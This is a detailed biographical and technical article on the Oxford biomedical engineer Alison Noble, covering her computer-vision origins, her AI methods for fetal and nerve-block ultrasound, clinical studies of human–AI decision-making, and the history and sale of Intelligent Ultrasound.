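# Alison Noble: biomedical engineer and Foreign Secretary of the Royal Society

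## Education, Oxford posts and honours

Alison Noble (born 1965) is a British biomedical engineer who holds the Technikos chair of biomedical engineering at the University of Oxford. She is known for methods that let computers interpret medical ultrasound. The university's profile *Alison Noble*, part of its series on women in AI, lists her early use of machine learning on these scans among her most significant contributions. She co-founded the company Intelligent Ultrasound to bring some of that work into clinics. Since 2023 she has been Foreign Secretary of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. In this role, which is not a government post, she leads the academy's international work. Her term runs to 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Indian Scientist Makes History With Appointment to UK's Royal Society* (2026).

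An ultrasound probe sends short pulses of high-frequency sound into the body and records the echoes from boundaries between tissues. The delay of an echo gives the depth of the boundary. Sound crosses soft tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so an echo from 10 centimetres down returns after roughly 130 microseconds. The strength of the echo sets the brightness of a pixel, and many neighbouring beams together form a grey picture of one slice through the body. That picture is hard to read. Tissue is full of structures too small for the machine to resolve, and their overlapping echoes interfere and cover the image in a grainy pattern called speckle. Bone and gas let almost no sound through, so they leave dark shadows that can hide part of an organ. The slice also depends on the angle of the probe, and a tilt of a few degrees gives a different cross-section of a fetal head and a different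 measurement. The results therefore depend heavily on the skill of the sonographer, the health professional who acquires and reads the scans. Medical image analysis uses computer methods to find, measure or classify structures in images like these. One of its basic tasks is segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a structure, such as the fetal head, so that software can measure it.

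### From robotics to computer vision

Noble read Engineering Science at St Hugh's College, Oxford, from 1983 to 1986 and took a first. In an interview with Rank Prize, *Alison Noble on women in engineering*, she said she chose the subject because of the excitement about robotics in the 1980s, which cheaper computer hardware was adding to. She recalled that women made up 10 to 12 per cent of her year and that she had one female lecturer in three years. She stayed on for a doctorate in computer vision, the attempt to make computers "see", and finished it in 1989 under Michael Brady with a thesis titled *Descriptions of image surfaces*.

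*Finding Corners*, a conference paper Noble published in 1987, illustrates the aim of her doctoral work. Edge detectors of the time marked places where brightness changes sharply in one direction, as it does across the side of a box. At the corner of the box, or where one outline disappears behind another, brightness changes in two directions at once, and even the best detector of the day, the Canny operator, was unreliable. These points also carry the most information about shape. Noble approached the problem by treating an image as a landscape in which the height at each pixel is its brightness.

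The first half of the paper is a proof about somebody else's program. Chris Harris had recently built a corner finder, known as the Plessey algorithm, that works as follows:

1. At each pixel, estimate the slope of the landscape in the two directions of the image, Ix and Iy.
2. Average the products Ix², Iy² and IxIy over a small window around the pixel, and arrange the averages in a 2×2 matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's two eigenvalues, which measure how much the brightness varies along two perpendicular directions. If both are small, the patch is flat. If one is large, it contains an edge. If both are large, it contains a corner.

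Noble explained why this works. The determinant of the matrix is ⟨Ix²⟩⟨Iy²⟩ − ⟨IxIy⟩², where angle brackets denote averages over the window. She showed that it equals a weighted sum of [(slope at the first pixel) × (slope at the second) × sin α]² over pairs of pixels, where α is the angle between the two slopes. The sum is zero along a straight edge, because all the slopes point the same way and every α is zero, and it grows where an outline bends. Harris's program therefore measures curvature using only first derivatives. Earlier corner finders had used second derivatives, which made false corners likely in noisy images.

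The proof holds for simple L-shaped corners, but Noble could not predict how the program would behave where three surfaces meet in a T. She proposed fitting a small smooth surface to the pixels around each point and classifying its shape by the sign of one number computed from its second derivatives. A positive value means a dome or a bowl, a negative value means a saddle, and zero means a surface that is flat or bends in only one direction, as along an edge. Clusters of domes and saddles then mark corners and junctions. In an image of a chessboard, the method found the crossings that the Canny operator failed to mark properly. In a picture of a cup, noise produced false labels, and Noble had to discard the points that fell below a statistical threshold. She called the results preliminary and left a proper model of noise for later. The title of her thesis suggests that she continued to treat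 images as surfaces.

### Aircraft engines at General Electric

In 1989 Noble moved to General Electric's corporate research centre in Niskayuna, New York. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, her job there was to develop systems for automated, image-based inspection of aircraft engines and for monitoring manufacturing processes. Much of the difficulty was in inspecting the inside of parts such as engine blades, which are intricate castings. A manufacturer has to know a casting's internal geometry before planning where to drill the cooling holes.

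*Template Guided Visual Inspection* (Noble, Nguyen and colleagues, 1992) described a system, still in development, that used adjustable templates of a part's expected shape to interpret an X-ray image, then tested statistically whether the part's dimensions were within tolerance.

A single X-ray image shows a solid object in only two dimensions, and computed tomography, which builds up the interior slice by slice, was too slow for the factory. *X-ray Metrology for Quality Assurance*, by Noble, Hartley and colleagues, describes a way to recover three-dimensional positions from a few views. The part moves in small steps between an X-ray source and a single line of detectors, and each step adds one line to the image. The part then rotates through a known angle for the next view. The resulting images have perspective along the line of detectors but not along the direction of travel, so the group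 replaced the usual camera model with one that fits this geometry.

The remaining step, in principle, is to trace a ray back from the same feature in each view and find where the rays cross. The rays miss each other slightly because there are errors in the image measurements and in the assumed positions of the source and the rotation axis. The method therefore adjusts the feature's position and the machine settings together to minimize the sum of two penalties, one for the distance between predicted and measured image points and one for departures of the settings from their expected values. Errors count for less in quantities that are more uncertain.

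Noble had left the company by the time the fullest account of this work appeared. In *High precision x-ray stereo for automated 3-D CAD-based inspection*, Noble, Gupta and colleagues (1998) reported a working prototype and used it to check the positions of drilled holes against the computer design of the part. Several of the same people also patented a calibration technique (Gupta, Noble and colleagues, *Method of calibration of imaging devices*). It was not a long step from this work to medicine. The 1998 paper notes that medical researchers were already reconstructing arteries from two X-ray views taken at right angles.

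### Return to Oxford and the Technikos chair

Noble returned to Oxford in 1995 to set up a biomedical image analysis group. According to St Hilda's College, in *Professor Alison Noble*, she then held academic posts at St Hugh's, Oriel and Wolfson colleges, received the title of professor in 2002 and took up the Technikos chair in 2011. The 2002 title was a personal distinction, while the Technikos chair is an established post, known as a statutory professorship. According to Rank Prize, in 2002 she became the youngest person, and jointly the first woman, to be Professor of Engineering Science, and she was later Oxford's first female statutory professor in engineering.

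The Royal Academy of Engineering dates that second distinction to 2008, which is probably a mistake. The university's planning committee did not make the rules for the biomedical engineering chairs until March 2009, and 2008 is the year the academy elected her a fellow. The date of 2011 also fits the career of her colleague Constantin Coussios. The Podium Institute (2026), the sports medicine centre he founded, says he was elected to the first statutory chair in biomedical engineering in 2011.

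Sanders (2006), in *£12m punt on spin-offs*, reported that Technikos, an investment firm set up by partners at the hedge fund Sloane Robinson to invest in academic institutions, would put £12 million into biomedical engineering at Oxford. The money would help pay for a new building for the university's Institute of Biomedical Engineering and would create jobs. In return, for 17 years, Technikos would receive half of Oxford's share of the equity or royalties from any associated spinouts (companies formed to commercialise university research). The deal did not change the researchers' rights in their inventions. The Engineer, in *Oxford University and Technikos sign £12 million deal*, added that the firm would help to spot promising technology, invest in the spinouts and advise them on management and marketing. The institute's director, Fred Cornhill, defended the deal by saying that "we are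 in an increasingly commercial age".

Neither Sanders nor The Engineer lists a professorship among the things the £12 million would buy, so it is unclear whether the firm paid for the chair or only gave it a name. Under the University of Oxford's *Professor of Biomedical Engineering and Technikos Professor of Biomedical Engineering* (2009), a regulation amended in July 2011, one of two chairs was to be the Technikos chair only for the first five years of its first holder's tenure. For an appointment in 2011, that period ended in 2016, but Oxford was still using the title for Noble in November 2026.

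### Running an institute, and a society

From 2012 to 2016 Noble directed the institute that Technikos had helped to build. Coussios succeeded her. According to the Podium Institute, the institute Noble had directed grew during his term from 16 academics in four strategic research areas to 30 in eight by 2025. She had also been founding director of a doctoral training centre in healthcare innovation. From 2016 to 2019 she was Associate Head of Oxford's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division, where she was responsible for innovation and industry partnerships and led the division's strategy for working with companies.

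Her main office outside Oxford in these years was the presidency of the Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention (MICCAI) Society, the international body for her field. She held it from 2013 to 2016, during ten years on the society's board. Her work then shifted to national roles. According to the Institute of Biomedical Engineering's *Professor Alison Noble*, she chaired the healthcare technologies advisory team of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, from 2017 to 2019. From 2018 to 2022 she sat on the engineering panel of the exercise that grades research at British universities. She continued her own research during this period, receiving a European grant for the ultrasound project PULSE in 2016 and a Turing AI fellowship in 2023.

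### Honours

Noble became a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2008 and of the Royal Society in 2017. The Royal Society's *Professor Alison Noble CBE FREng FRS* describes her as distinguished for her contributions to biomedical image analysis. In 2019 she received the society's Gabor Medal for solving several key problems in that field and for a substantial advance in automatically extracting clinically useful information from ultrasound scans.

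Noble was the first recipient of the International Federation of Medical and Biological Engineering's Laura Bassi Award, in 2015, and received the MICCAI Society's Enduring Impact Award in 2019. *Alison Noble*, a biography from the University of Oxford's Medical Sciences Division, explains both awards only in general terms, as recognition of her contributions to biomedical engineering. In 2022 she received a distinguished researcher award from the British Machine Vision Association, which covers computer vision, the field she started in.

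Noble became an OBE (Officer of the Order of the British Empire) in 2013 for services to science and engineering, and a CBE (Commander of the same order) in 2023. The Oxford Magazine's *King's Birthday Honours List 2023* (2023) lists the CBE as "for services to Engineering and Biomedical Imaging". A CBE does not carry the title Dame, which belongs to the next class up, Dame Commander.

### Present posts outside the Royal Society

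Several biographies of Noble are out of date. The Oxford Trust's *Professor Alison Noble*, for instance, lists her as Associate Head of the Oxford division, a post she left in 2019, and as chief technology officer of Intelligent Ultrasound, which its owner sold in 2024. She has been a trustee of the Oxford Trust since 2015. The trust promotes enterprise and brings science and engineering to schools and the public around Oxford.

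Since 2024 she has also been a trustee of Health Data Research UK, the national institute for health data research. At Oxford she is her division's director of the Oxford-UBS Applied AI Centre, a partnership with the Swiss bank UBS on AI for the financial sector. She also holds two posts closer to her research. According to *Alison Noble*, the biography published by Oxford's engineering department, she co-leads the imaging theme of the Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, which the National Institute for Health and Care Research funds, and co-directs the Hong Kong Centre for Cerebro-cardiovascular Health Engineering. In 2026 she chaired a selection panel for the Schmidt Science Fellowships, having sat on the final selection since 2022. The Institute of Biomedical Engineering also lists senior fellowships at institutes for advanced study in Hong Kong and Munich, without dates.

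## Research on reading ultrasound with computers

Over two decades, Noble's research on ultrasound has moved from finding outlines in a single image to modelling what a sonographer does during a whole scan. The obstetrician Aris Papageorghiou co-authored her group's main fetal studies from 2019 onwards. Other researchers are first authors on nearly all of the papers.

### Finding boundaries

Segmenting a heart chamber or a fetal head means finding its edge, and the edge detectors of Noble's student years do this badly on ultrasound. Speckle produces steep changes in brightness all over the image, and a wall that lies along the direction of the beam reflects little sound to the probe, so it disappears from the image. A program therefore needs prior information about the structure it is meant to find.

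Noble and Djamal Boukerroui surveyed the field in *Ultrasound image segmentation* (2006). They reviewed the clinical applications, noting how thoroughly researchers had validated the methods in each. They then classified the methods by the prior information each one used, and picked out ten papers with original ideas particularly suited to ultrasound.

In a heart scan, for instance, a program can assume that the wall of a chamber is a smooth closed curve that moves only a little from one frame to the next. In a fetal scan, it can assume that the skull is close to an ellipse. The program marks the pixels likely to be bone, fits the ellipse that passes closest to them, and calculates the circumference as roughly π/2 times the sum of the long and short diameters. Diameters of 11.5 and 9.5 centimetres give a circumference of about 33 centimetres, which corresponds to an age of pregnancy on a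 growth chart. Assuming an ellipse lets the program fill the gaps that shadows leave, but it also pulls the outline of an oddly shaped head towards a normal one.

Learned models have replaced many of these hand-written rules. The 2024 review *Ultrasound Image Analysis with Vision Transformers* describes a network by Yang and colleagues that measures head circumference. It combines a convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over the image to pick up local detail, with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to each other. It outputs the position and dimensions of the ellipse directly, without a separate fitting step. The method still treats the skull as an ellipse, but the network learns from labelled examples what a skull looks like among speckle and shadow.

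The effort has shifted to labelling images. Each new structure usually needs its own labelled images, training and validation, according to *Text-prompted foundation-model segmentation of intrapartum fetal ultrasound* (July 2026). A network may also become less accurate when the scanner or scanning protocol changes, according to the review *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* (October 2026).

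### PULSE and the sonographer's gaze

All of these methods start from an image that somebody has already acquired, and learning to acquire one takes years. *Transforming obstetric ultrasound into data science* (Drukker, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes the process as a loop in which the sonographer moves the probe, sees the picture on the screen change and moves the probe again. PULSE, which began recruiting in Oxford in May 2018, set out to record the whole loop during routine pregnancy scans.

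A video card captured everything the ultrasound machine displayed, at 30 frames a second. An eye tracker under the screen tracked where the sonographer looked, without a light or other sign that it was running. A motion sensor on the probe took 100 readings a second. Two microphones, one near the sonographer and one near the patient, let the researchers separate the sonographer's speech from everyone else's. The researchers planned to record 3,000 scans by up to 20 sonographers.

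Drukker and colleagues first used the recordings to find out how sonographers spend their time. They had 341 mid-pregnancy scans, averaging 36 minutes each, from ten sonographers, which was too much to label by hand. An obstetric ultrasound expert and seven image scientists labelled short clips from 62 of the scans, and the team trained a network on those clips to label the rest. In a check on 28 scans, the network agreed with manual labels 76.4 per cent of the time, about as often as the human labellers agreed with one another. Sonographers spent 21.5 per cent of an average scan on the heart and 11.4 per cent on the head and brain.

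The recordings also let researchers study human error. At a third-trimester growth scan, the sonographer usually knows how far along the pregnancy is, and therefore what measurements to expect. *Expected‐value bias in routine third‐trimester growth scans* (2020) used PULSE scans to study whether this knowledge influences the measurements. Eye tracking is useful here because it records each time the sonographer looks at the measurement displayed on the screen. Such bias would also affect software, because a network trained on biased measurements will reproduce the bias.

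Droste, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Ultrasound Image Representation Learning by Modeling Sonographer Visual Attention*, asked whether a network could learn about fetal anatomy from gaze alone. People look at the informative parts of an image, so the eye tracker supplies a kind of label that costs no one any extra work. The experiment used 135 mid-pregnancy scans:

1. The researchers kept every eighth usable frame, 403,070 in all. They turned the gaze points on each frame into a heat map S, with a soft spot around each point, and scaled it so that its values added up to 1.
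2. They trained a convolutional network to predict a map Ŝ from the frame alone, by minimising the sum of S log(S/Ŝ) over all pixels. This sum is zero when the maps match, and it grows when the network gives a low probability to places where the sonographer looked.
3. They replaced the network's last layers with a classifier and trained it further on 1,129 labelled frames of 13 standard planes (the cross-sections that a screening scan has to include) and 1,127 background frames.

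The network that had learned from gaze found the standard planes better than the same network trained from random starting values. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true planes detected, was 9.6 per cent higher on average and 15.3 per cent higher for planes of the heart. The randomly started network is a fairly weak baseline, since it had seen only the 2,256 labelled frames. The gain was also measured on sorting stored frames, and it would take a clinical trial to find out whether a sonographer working with such a network would miss fewer abnormalities.

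Later studies used the other recordings. *Gaze-Probe Joint Guidance with Multi-task Learning in Obstetric Ultrasound Scanning* (2023) combined gaze with probe movement in 551 scans by 17 sonographers, and Jiao, Alsharid and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-visual modelling in a clinical setting*, combined speech with video. All of this work used data from one hospital. When a routine scan raised a suspicion, the woman went to the fetal medicine unit for another scan, which PULSE did not record, so the data show much more normal anatomy than disease. There are also few independent checks. The 2023 review *Evolving the Era of 5D Ultrasound* found eight studies of how sonographers work through a scan, all from the Oxford group and all using PULSE data.

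### Sharing decisions with an AI system

Noble's 2023 Turing AI fellowship is a five-year programme on how clinicians work with AI models. According to the University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowship* website, full automation has had most of the attention, but systems that share tasks and decisions with people are arguably more useful in healthcare. The AI might act as an instructor, a peer or an assistant. Researchers still know little about how people and AI systems make decisions together, or what makes a clinician trust such a system.

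In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that clinicians will trust a system more, rely on it more and make better decisions if it explains itself. The participants were nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training. Seven of the ten did pregnancy scans every day. All ten looked at 65 stored images of fetal heads, from pregnancies of 13 to 42 weeks, and estimated the age of each fetus by eye. They did this in three stages at least a day apart, with more help each time.

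The model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images and chooses an age range, usually about two weeks wide. Its explanation consists of the comparisons that counted most, in the form "this looks like that". Because a clinician could not take in dozens of comparisons, Nicolson and colleagues pruned the model so that four accounted for 80 per cent of its reasoning on average, up from 42 per cent.

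| Stage | What clinicians saw | Mean error (days) | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image only | 23.5 | 35% | 3.18 |
| 2 | Image and model's estimate | 15.7 | 70% | 3.33 |
| 3 | Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 73% | 3.39 |

Seeing the model's estimate cut the clinicians' error by a third (p = 0.008). Adding explanations reduced it further, but that drop could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians as a group would have done better by copying it. They also all went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

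Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. One of those who got worse wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would improve.

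Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. One of their measures of reliance is the weight of advice:

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A clinician who first estimates 30 weeks, sees that the model's estimate is 24 and settles on 26 has moved four of the six weeks towards the model, a weight of about 0.67. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, a difference that could again be chance. More reliance is not always better, so the researchers also counted how often it was appropriate. They counted it as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and did not move towards it otherwise. That share was 65.8 per cent without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, also not a significant change.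 Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, within the range of chance. By the end of the study, the clinicians were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

The study had only ten participants, and its task was artificial. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and are not trained to do it by eye, so their errors and the benefit of advice were both probably larger than they would be in a clinic. The style of explanation was also new to them, and they might get better at using it over months. The results still pose a problem for regulators. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to interpret the systems' output with the help of available tools, but some of these clinicians did worse with such a tool than without it.

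### Training across hospitals

The fellowship also covers federated learning, which trains one model across several sites while each keeps its own data. Noble explained in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Professors awarded prestigious UKRI Turing AI World-Leading Fellowships* that rules against sharing data between sites restrict international research. In the basic version of federated learning, a central server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and sends back only the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and sends out the result for another round.

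Suppose hospital A has 3,000 scans and hospital B has 1,000, and A returns 0.20 for one parameter while B returns 0.60. The server sets the new value to (3,000 × 0.20 + 1,000 × 0.60) / 4,000 = 0.30, where a plain average would give 0.40. It does the same for every other parameter, often millions of them, over many rounds.

The weighting favours the large hospital, which is a problem if the small one has different patients or cheaper machines. Federated learning also does not guarantee privacy, because parameters can reveal something about the scans used to train them. The Institute of Biomedical Engineering's list of Noble's 2026 publications includes FedExIT, a method by Saha, Mishra and colleagues for networks of sites where labels are incomplete, some categories are missing and others are extremely rare.

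### Matching speech to pictures

In *A visually grounded language model for fetal ultrasound understanding* (2026), Guo, Alsharid and colleagues used the PULSE audio to build Sonomate, a model that links what is on the screen with what sonographers say about it. The data are 525 scans by seven sonographers, totalling 151 hours. Speech recognition software turned the audio into 79,885 sentences.

Earlier models of this type learned from pictures with captions. The model turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts it so that the lists become more alike for matching pairs and less alike for mismatched ones. Guo and colleagues applied the same method first to whole videos and their transcripts, then to single sentences and the frames on screen when they were spoken.

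Matching single sentences was harder, because only about a third of them have anything to do with the picture. The rest are remarks such as "Sorry about that." The researchers listed words for things visible on a scan and also trained the model on a version of each sentence that kept only those words. Sonographers also tend to name a structure before they find it, as in "Looking at the femur next", so the researchers counted the frames that accompany the next two sentences as matches too. As training went on, they gradually replaced the matches based on timing with the model's own.

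Guo and colleagues tested Sonomate on 5,225 images of eight second-trimester views, without first training it on labelled images. Its recall, the share of images of a view that it identified correctly, was 77.2 per cent. Recall was 33.2 per cent for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on captions from biomedical articles, and 13.3 per cent for CLIP, which was trained on general web content and did about as well as guessing among the eight views. Sonomate did comparably well on images from Barcelona, taken by other operators on different machines. In a quiz of 100 images, it did better than four people who had seen two examples of each view, but clearly worse than four experts. It tends to confuse the femur with the spine, since both are bone, and it does poorly on images that have shadows or are zoomed in too far.

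With further training, Sonomate answered questions about single images with an average accuracy of 84 per cent. *FETAL-GAUGE* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2025) tested several general and medical models on its own questions about fetal scans, and the best got 55 per cent right. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap is only a rough sign of what specialised training adds. Sonomate's ratings of a sonographer's skill need more caution, because they were checked against ratings from another of the group's own models.

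Guo and colleagues intend Sonomate for trainees and newly qualified sonographers, and say it is not for diagnosis. They expect it to warn users when they have forgotten a view, which would save some women a repeat scan. That is plausible, but the tests used stored images and recordings, and did not measure whether trainees scan better with Sonomate or whether mothers and babies benefit.

### Liver disease in rural Uganda

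Noble has also worked with Eloise Ockenden and Goylette Chami, of Oxford's Big Data Institute, on ultrasound for places that may have no trained sonographer. Schistosomiasis is an infection with parasitic worms whose eggs can lodge in the liver and scar the tissue around the branches of the portal vein. This scarring, periportal fibrosis, can be fatal. About one in eight people (12.1 per cent) in a study population in three rural Ugandan districts had it in 2022, according to *Government health care worker training needs for intestinal schistosomiasis morbidity management* (2026). Ultrasound is the only method the World Health Organization recommends for diagnosing the fibrosis, as Ockenden (2024) notes, but the cheap portable machines that reach villages may give poorer images. Experts have also proposed several systems for grading the scarring, and Ockenden, Frischer and colleagues (2024)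 set out to trace and compare them in a systematic review.

*SchistoTrackNet* (Ockenden, Anguajibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on images from 1,533 people aged 5 to 84 in three rural Ugandan districts. The network distinguishes several patterns and degrees of scarring, not just whether there is any. Ockenden and colleagues compared its output with fresh readings by experienced sonographers and examined its errors. They see its main use as large-scale surveillance of the disease. Mutebe, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Automated Detection of Periportal Fibrosis in Ultrasound Imaging*, leave such grading of scarring to future work on their own detector.

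A companion model, *SchistoTrackVideoNet* (2026), works from standard sweeps of the probe, which are easier to record than a well-chosen still image. It used sweeps from 2,140 people. When the model was set to catch at least 90 per cent of cases, between 10 and 56 per cent of the people it flagged for a pattern had it, depending on the pattern.

Figures like these arise partly because most people in a survey are healthy. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of cases and correctly clears 80 per cent of people without the disease. Among 1,000 people, 121 of them with fibrosis, it would flag about 109 of the sick and 176 of the healthy. Fewer than two in five of those flagged would be ill. A survey that estimates how common the disease is can correct for errors of this size, but a patient with a positive result would still need a second reading by a trained sonographer, and these districts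 have few of them.

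## Intelligent Ultrasound, from laboratory to sale

Sonographers measure a fetus on still images saved during the scan, so an image taken at the wrong angle spoils the measurement. Hospitals audit saved images for such mistakes, but manual audits are slow, and an auditor may find a poor image only after the patient has gone home. Noble recalled in the University of Oxford's *Proposed sale of Clinical AI Business to GE HealthCare for £40.5 million* that Intelligent Ultrasound started with a casual conversation outside Green Templeton College. She and Papageorghiou discussed whether engineers could ensure that every image was good enough for clinical measurement. Papageorghiou was interested partly because international studies of maternal health needed support with ultrasound scanning.

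### From Oxford spinout to listed group

Noble and Papageorghiou founded the company in 2012. Papageorghiou calls himself "an academic co-founder", which may mean there were others from outside the university, but Oxford names none. The company drew on Noble's ultrasound research from before PULSE. Oxford's technology transfer office backed a £610,000 seed round, according to Global Venturing's *Medaphor picks up Intelligent Ultrasound*, and Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, gave the company a grant. It was an early spinout under the university's deal with Technikos.

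Noble's posts at the company are hard to date. The Institute of Biomedical Engineering lists her as co-founder, director and senior consultant but gives no dates. The Oxford Trust calls her chief technology officer in a biography that must have been written between 2017 and 2019, judging by the other posts and honours it mentions.

By September 2016 the spinout had lost £2.1 million in total and owed £52,000 more than it owned. A year later it found a buyer in MedaPhor, a Cardiff company listed on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms. MedaPhor made simulators for doctors and sonographers to practise scanning. In *Acquisition and Placing* (2017), MedaPhor's directors reasoned that portable scanners were getting cheaper, but that unskilled users would not take up ultrasound in large numbers until the machines could help them scan and make decisions.

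MedaPhor offered up to £3.6 million for the spinout, nearly all of it in new shares. Part of the price depended on the spinout signing a contract with an equipment manufacturer by the end of 2017. MedaPhor's *Annual Report & Accounts 2017* (2018) gives the final price as £3.0 million, including £72,000 in cash. The deal valued the MedaPhor shares issued to the sellers at 16.22p each, while MedaPhor was selling new shares to investors at 12.5p.

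The investment company IP Group owned 34 per cent of MedaPhor and 30 per cent of the spinout, and the deal would give it and its subsidiary Parkwalk more than half of MedaPhor's shares. MedaPhor therefore needed the approval of its independent shareholders. Technikos was due to receive 891,255 MedaPhor shares, worth about £145,000 at the agreed price.

MedaPhor completed the purchase on 6 October 2017 and soon wrote off the £3.3 million of goodwill from this acquisition and an earlier one. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. The directors still expected both investments to pay off, but accounting rules did not let them count future revenue from unfinished products.

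In January 2019 MedaPhor renamed itself Intelligent Ultrasound Group, a change the company said reflected its expansion into AI. From then on the Oxford spinout, Intelligent Ultrasound Limited, shared the name with its listed parent.

### Checking fetal scans

The spinout's main product, ScanNav, automated the audit of saved images. The version that MedaPhor described in 2018 assessed each image as the sonographer saved it. It used more than 50 criteria to check whether the scan included every view that England's mid-pregnancy screening programme requires, and whether each view was good enough. The sonographer could replace a poor image while the patient was still on the couch. ScanNav had learned the criteria from more than 350,000 images that a panel of experienced sonographers had audited.

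The software checked only whether an image met the standard. The sonographer still moved the probe, chose whether to repeat an image and looked for abnormalities. MedaPhor reported that in early tests ScanNav was as good as an expert sonographer at assessing images, but gave no figures. A pilot began at St George's Hospital in London in February 2018 to find out how such software would fit into the routine of a busy fetal medicine department.

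Most hospitals encountered the technology as part of a GE machine. According to Intelligent Ultrasound's *Proposed sale of the Clinical AI Business to GE HealthCare* (2024), the group licensed its software in July 2019 to GE HealthCare, then the medical arm of General Electric, where Noble had worked 25 years earlier. The licence ran until 2029 and gave GE first refusal on the group's AI products for women's health. GE launched the software in September 2020 as SonoLyst, an optional extra on one of its Voluson ultrasound machines. A fully automated version became standard on two more expensive models in September 2023 and on another in April 2024. AuntMinnie's *GE HealthCare to acquire Intelligent Ultrasound's clinical AI unit* explains that the original, SonoLyst X/IR, analyses images, while the automated version, SonoLystlive, helps to acquire them in real time.

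In its announcements, the group names a regulator for the nerve-block product but not for SonoLyst. GE sells SonoLyst as a feature of its scanners, so any clearance for it is probably part of the scanner's clearance.

### Labelling anatomy for nerve blocks

A peripheral nerve block numbs part of the body with local anaesthetic injected close to a nerve, and can spare a patient a general anaesthetic. The anaesthetist uses ultrasound to find the nerve and keep the needle away from arteries and the linings of the lung and abdomen. Nerves are hard to recognise on a scan, and many anaesthetists lack the training.

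ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block runs on a separate screen beside the ultrasound machine, whose own display does not change. The separate screen shows the same live picture with structures coloured in, for example red for an artery and yellow for a bundle of nerves. The software uses a segmentation network trained on more than 800,000 images. It labels structures but doesn't advise where to put the needle or inject the anaesthetic. The anaesthetist chooses the block, finds the view, judges whether the colours are right and guides the needle. MedaPhor had earlier planned a more ambitious product, a headset that would project the scan onto the patient's body and track the tip of the needle.

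The device gained approval for clinical use in Europe in April 2021, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears Intelligent Ultrasound's AI for real-time guidance in nerve block injections* dates its British clearance to the same spring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no category for such a device. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block* created one in Class II, the middle of three risk levels. American clinicians may use the device only on adults and only before inserting the needle.

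In October 2023 the FDA (2023) extended the clearance from nine regions of the body to ten, adding the femoral nerve block, after a test on 183 scans. The software labelled safety-critical structures correctly in 96.7 per cent of scans, mislabelled them in 1.1 per cent and missed them in 2.2 per cent. To pass, it needed to label at least 80 per cent correctly, mislabel fewer than 5 per cent and miss fewer than 15 per cent. The limit on mislabelling is presumably stricter because an anaesthetist who trusts a wrong label could steer the needle into an artery.

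### How well the nerve-block software works

Noble co-authored two published evaluations, and company employees were among her co-authors on both. *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia* (Bowness, Burckett-St Laurent and colleagues, 2022) tested the accuracy of the colours. Four specialists in Oregon scanned nine regions on both sides of the body in 40 healthy volunteers, which gave 720 video clips. The researchers added the colours afterwards. Three other specialists then reviewed each clip with and without the colours, and the majority view counted.

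The reviewers reached a majority verdict on 1,624 structures and judged the software right on 93.5 per cent. It had coloured the wrong place in 3.0 per cent of cases and missed a structure in 3.5 per cent. (The paper's abstract swaps these two error rates.) Accuracy was 98.3 per cent for the nerves above the collarbone but only 76.2 per cent for the suprainguinal fascia iliaca block, near the groin, where the software put more than a fifth of the labels in the wrong place. Beginners, who would be the most likely to rely on these labels, would also be the least likely to notice the mistakes.

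The reviewers also judged that the colours would lower the risk of nerve injury in 63 per cent of cases and raise it in under 2 per cent. These are opinions about recorded clips, since nobody in the study received an injection. The reviewers could see the software's output while forming their own views, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

It is also hard to say whether a nerve label is correct because experts disagree about where nerves are. *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures* reports a study in which 19 specialists outlined 100 structures in 30 videos. The study compared the outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If two people each mark 100 pixels and have 48 in common, the score is 0.48. The experts' average agreement with one another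 was 0.48 on nerves and 0.88 on arteries. The software's agreement with the experts was slightly lower, at 0.41 on nerves and 0.86 on arteries.

A more useful test is whether people scan better with the device. Bowness, Macfarlane and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning*, recruited 21 anaesthetists who were not experts in these blocks and gave them two hours of teaching. Each then scanned healthy volunteers for six blocks, alternating between scans with and without the device. An expert watched and recorded whether the anaesthetist had found the right view and could name the structures in it.

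| Measure | With the device | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct view | 56 of 62 scans (90%) | 47 of 62 scans (76%) | 0.031 |
| Structures correctly identified | 188 of 212 (89%) | 161 of 208 (77%) | 0.002 |
| Median confidence (0–10) | 8 | 7 | 0.155 |
| Median expert rating (0–10) | 7 | 7 | 0.225 |
| Mean scan time | 76 seconds | 75 seconds | 0.881 |

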